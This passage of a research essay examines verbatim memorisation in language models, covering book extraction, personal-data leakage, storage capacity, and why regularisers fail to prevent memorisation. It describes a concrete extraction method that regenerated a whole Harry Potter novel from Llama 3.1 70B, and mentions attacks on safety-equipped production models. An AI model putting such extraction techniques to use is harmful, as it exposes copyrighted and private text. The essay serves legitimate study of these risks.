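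A figure can also be low because the prompts were short. 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but almost 80% was extractable with 800-token prompts.

In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to generate an entire novel, the first *Harry Potter* book. They started with its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. The prompt soon contained only text the model had generated, apart from the chapter headings, which they inserted because the model tended to stop at the ends of chapters. The output's similarity to the 304-page book was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

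In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study the same question for commercial systems. El Zein and colleagues describe attacks that extracted long copyrighted passages even from production models with safety mechanisms.

### Personal data and cues in the prompt

A model can guess an email address, though it could not guess the text of a whole novel. If a web page names Maria Keller and mentions keller-design.com, a model may complete her address correctly without having stored it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many reported leaks of personal data are guesses of this kind.

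One study tested three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The models' training data is public, so the study took real email addresses and phone numbers from it and prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each one. It also measured how much of the answer already appeared in the prompt. The basic measure divides the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer by the length of the answer, with adjustments for email addresses and phone numbers.

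The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For the addresses it got right, the prompt revealed 90% of the answer on average, compared with 50% for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 85% for those it got right and 18% for the others. When Luo and colleagues kept only the prompts that revealed less than half of the answer, the success rate for email addresses was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits.

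Other tests gave similar results. When the researchers built prompts from a person's details, such as a name, the largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of prompts and the right phone number for less than 0.01%. It could infer email addresses from names whether or not the addresses were in its training data, which is good evidence that it was guessing. Requests for lists of addresses or phone numbers produced very few real ones, and eight membership inference attacks did little better than chance.

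The filter may also discard real memorisation. If a model had stored Maria Keller's address, the filter could still exclude it because the page contains her name. Comparing each model with one that had not trained on the page would show whether it had memorised the address. The models are also fairly small. Llama 1 13B memorised only 2% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, compared with 35% for the 65B version, so low rates at 13 billion parameters provide little reassurance about models several times larger.

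The number of correct email addresses rose from 111 for the smallest model to 364 and then 527 for the largest. If most of these were guesses, the number may have risen because larger models are better at using cues, rather than because they memorise more. Likewise, a regulariser that reduced the count might have made the model worse at guessing without removing anything it had memorised.

### The missing comparison

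None of these released models has a counterpart trained without the regulariser. Ordinary training, including its regularisation, can leave a whole novel in the weights, as it did with Llama 3.1 70B, but we cannot tell how much more that model would have memorised without weight decay. Comparing different models does not solve this, because Llama and Qwen also differ in their training data, the number of copies of each book and the length of training. Comparing VaultGemma with ordinary Gemma models is closer to a matched comparison, but it tests differential privacy, and VaultGemma's training recipe differed in other ways.

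A model may fail to memorise a book because it trained on far more text than it could store, so the low extraction rates for most books are not evidence that regularisation works.

### How much a model can store

To estimate that limit, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits for each 64-token sequence. They measured the total number of bits the trained model saved when used to compress its training sequences. As the number of training sequences increased, this total rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity.

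The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

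For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate gives

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits} \approx 3.6\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. Its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token, or 0.1 bits for a 50-token passage, so it cannot memorise most of its training data, with or without regularisation.

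The same capacity is enough to store many whole books. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, and reciting it requires 3 bits per token beyond what the model knows about language in general. The novel then takes up 300,000 bits, and the model could hold about 96,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. Limited capacity therefore explains why average memorisation is low, but it does not prevent the model from memorising a particular book.

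The capacity figure for the 8-billion-parameter model is extrapolated from models at most 1/400 of its size, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other architectures or training methods. They also cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce the capacity to 2 gigabytes, still a tiny fraction of 7 terabytes.

Reaching full capacity also takes a lot of repetition. In one experiment, a model trained about 256 times on each of 8 million random sequences stored only a little over half as much as it did when trained on smaller datasets. Morris and colleagues expect further training would have closed the gap. A model trained on most of its text only about once probably stores much less than its capacity.

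A model trained on real text can learn general patterns as well as store examples. Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web text and found that memorisation rose with dataset size until the models reached capacity, then fell. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached a model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. One explanation is that a model at capacity has to use the same stored information for many examples, which favours general patterns. If so, a large dataset has much the same effect as a regulariser.

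With enough data, the models on average reproduced training text no more often than new text, but there were exceptions. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on about 65,000 mostly English sequences, most strongly memorised those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the 20 most strongly memorised sequences contained text in other languages, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. None of the sequences had duplicates, so repetition does not explain the memorisation. The theory of long-tailed data predicts that a learner will memorise rare examples in particular.

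### Does regularisation get weaker as models grow?

The link between size and memorisation is well established. Luo and colleagues credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' work from 2021 and 2022 with showing that memorisation depends on the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the number of copies of a text in the training data. Slack and Al Moubayed cite a 2022 study by Kushal Tirumala and colleagues, which found that larger models memorise faster and that weight decay and dropout do not fully prevent memorisation. These studies used older models, but the results of Cooper and colleagues follow the same general pattern.

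That larger models memorise more does not mean that regularisers have a weaker effect on them. A regulariser could remove the same share of memorisation at every size while the total still rose. Slack and Al Moubayed provide some of the few data on this question. They fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes, and measured the percentage of examples that each model had memorised:

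| Model | No mitigation | N-gram penalty | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.20 | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.00 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.01 | 4.92 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.95 | 5.38 | 6.28 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.82 | 6.54 | 7.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.67 | 7.40 | 8.28 |

The n-gram penalty raises the loss when the model becomes much more confident in a short phrase than it was before fine-tuning. Like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, it uses the starting model as a reference, but it applies to the training text and penalises only increases in confidence. It cut memorisation by about 70% at every model size and lowered task performance by roughly 5 points. The goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of training, cut memorisation by 65% to 72%. Neither method became proportionally weaker in larger models, but the amount of memorisation left roughly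 doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

Slack and Al Moubayed report results for each of the six models on three kinds of task. In 15 of these 18 combinations, the n-gram penalty left between 29.8% and 30.0% of the original memorisation. Averages over ten random runs would normally vary more, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

No comparable experiment appears to exist for pretraining. It would require training models of several sizes on the same data, each with and without the same regulariser. The reasons below are therefore possible explanations for a weakening that researchers have not measured directly. Some of them explain why regularisation works less well for language models than for classifiers, rather than why it works less well as models grow.

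### The text is its own target

The training objective of a language model with a bottleneck rewards a correct memorised continuation, because the training text is also the target. This follows from the objective and doesn't require an experiment to establish.

Memorisation can greatly reduce the prediction loss. Suppose general patterns give the next token a probability of 10%, and memorisation raises it to nearly 100%. The loss then falls by about 3.3 bits. If the penalty weight β is 0.001, this reduction outweighs the penalty on up to 3,300 bits of extra information in the representation Z.

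El Zein and colleagues' bottleneck reduced extraction, but they trained it on reasoning examples, so reciting novels never lowered its loss. A direct test would be to train a second copy on the novels with the same penalties. If the passages became extractable again, the choice of training target would explain the original reduction.

This argument is mainly about the difference between language models and image classifiers, whose targets are short labels. Model size matters only indirectly, because a larger model has memorised more continuations that can lower the loss.

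### Seventeen bits per token

Another derived argument concerns how little information recitation needs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, naming the next one takes at most

$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17\ \text{bits}$$

A bottleneck just before the output layer needs to pass at most 17 bits per position for the model to reproduce a passage exactly.

Ordinary prediction needs much of the same information as recitation. Suppose the next token has an entropy of 10 bits without any context, and a good model reduces this to 3 bits. The representation Z then has to carry 7 bits about the next token for ordinary prediction and 10 for perfect recitation. Even a limit between 7 and 10 bits might not stop recitation, because the penalty applies to the average, so Z could carry 10 bits in memorised passages and fewer where the text is easy to predict.

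A bottleneck in an earlier layer has to pass on enough information to identify the passage, and the weights can supply the rest. This also takes few bits, since 44 are enough to identify any position in a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

Both calculations assume a perfectly efficient code, and a real network may need many more bits. The digit classifiers of Alemi and colleagues came close to the theoretical minimum before errors rose sharply, which suggests that networks can learn efficient codes, at least for a task with ten classes rather than 128,000.

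Researchers could test the argument by leaving the noise on and strengthening the penalty in steps, measuring the KL divergence per position, the extraction of training text and the loss on new prose at each step. If the model stopped reciting training text but could still predict new prose while Z carried far more than 17 bits, the calculation would not describe the limit that matters in practice.

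### Routes around a middle layer

A bottleneck limits only the information that passes through it. If a skip connection carries the original vector past a bottleneck in a middle layer, later layers still receive the uncompressed detail.

Attention provides a second route, because later layers can combine small amounts of information from many positions. If the vectors at nine positions each carry 5 different bits about where the text comes from, together they carry 45, which is more than the 44 needed to identify a place in the training set.

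Large language models might preserve memorised text through these routes, but this is still a conjecture. The indirect evidence comes from smaller systems. El Zein and Henderson had to remove a skip connection from their text encoder, and Becker and colleagues found that memorisation shifted to earlier layers in an image transformer.

Better designs could close both routes. A bottleneck can replace the whole vector at a given layer, and NVIB also penalises the number of active positions, which limits what attention can collect. Researchers could measure the effect of each route by putting the same bottleneck in the same middle layer with and without a skip connection, then repeating the test with later layers unable to read earlier positions. If extraction of training data barely changed, these routes would not explain why the effect is weak.

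### Little overfitting to penalise

Pretraining usually covers most of the text only about once. A model processing a passage for the first time predicts it no better than other new text, so average training and test performance differ little. Methods that respond to this difference have little to respond to, even if the model has memorised some passages completely.

Suppose a model has memorised 0.6% of its training text, the extraction rate of Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, and saves 3 bits on each memorised token. This lowers its average loss by only 0.018 bits per token, a difference that a developer would hardly notice when choosing the strength of weight decay by its effect on the average loss.

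Measurements support parts of this explanation. Morris and colleagues found no difference in extraction, on average, between training text and new text once the dataset was large enough. Slack and Al Moubayed found that models being fine-tuned memorised many examples before their predictions on held-out text were at their best, so ordinary early stopping comes too late to prevent this. Stopping training once the output overlapped too much with the training text reduced memorisation by about 55%, but left task performance about 8 points below the best.

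It is still a conjecture that regularisation fails in pretraining because the model does not overfit. Weight decay shrinks the weights whether or not the model overfits, and a KL penalty on the weights applies to any stored information. Weight decay is also unreliable under repeated training, since it failed when Hans and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the same articles. The explanation therefore fits early stopping and the way developers choose their settings better than it fits penalties on the weights.

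To settle the question, researchers could plant unique passages in a large dataset, train several models on it for one pass, each with a different strength of weight decay, and compare how much of the planted text each model retained. If stronger weight decay greatly reduced memorisation while the average loss stayed about the same, the problem would be how developers tune the penalty.

### Repeated passages and a fixed penalty

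The theory of weight penalties predicts that enough copies of a passage will outweigh any fixed penalty, because each copy increases how much memorising the passage reduces the loss, while the penalty for storing it stays the same. Measurements support this prediction. For example, strong L2 regularisation failed at the highest number of repetitions in the experiment by Downey and colleagues. The famous quotations that models from different companies have all memorised are also consistent with it, though nobody controlled the number of copies in those cases.

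Whether this makes regularisation weaker at scale depends on how the loss is defined. The derivation assumes that training sums the loss over the whole dataset. A larger collection of web pages will usually contain more copies of a popular passage, so more passages will outweigh a fixed β. But if training minimises the average loss with a fixed penalty, what matters is the passage's share of the dataset. A collection ten times as large with ten times as many copies then leaves the balance between loss and penalty unchanged. Ordinary weight decay is closer to this second case, because its strength at each step does not depend on the size of the dataset.

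Repetition also cannot explain the whole effect of model size. Meta used the same data practices for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so both were probably trained on the first *Harry Potter* novel about equally often, yet 2.6% of it is extractable from the 8B model and 96.3% from the 70B model. Researchers could separate these influences by planting passages in datasets of different sizes, keeping the number of copies fixed in some and their share of the data fixed in others. Training models of several sizes on each dataset, with the same regularisation penalty, would show whether memorisation depends on the number of copies, their share of the data or the size of the model.
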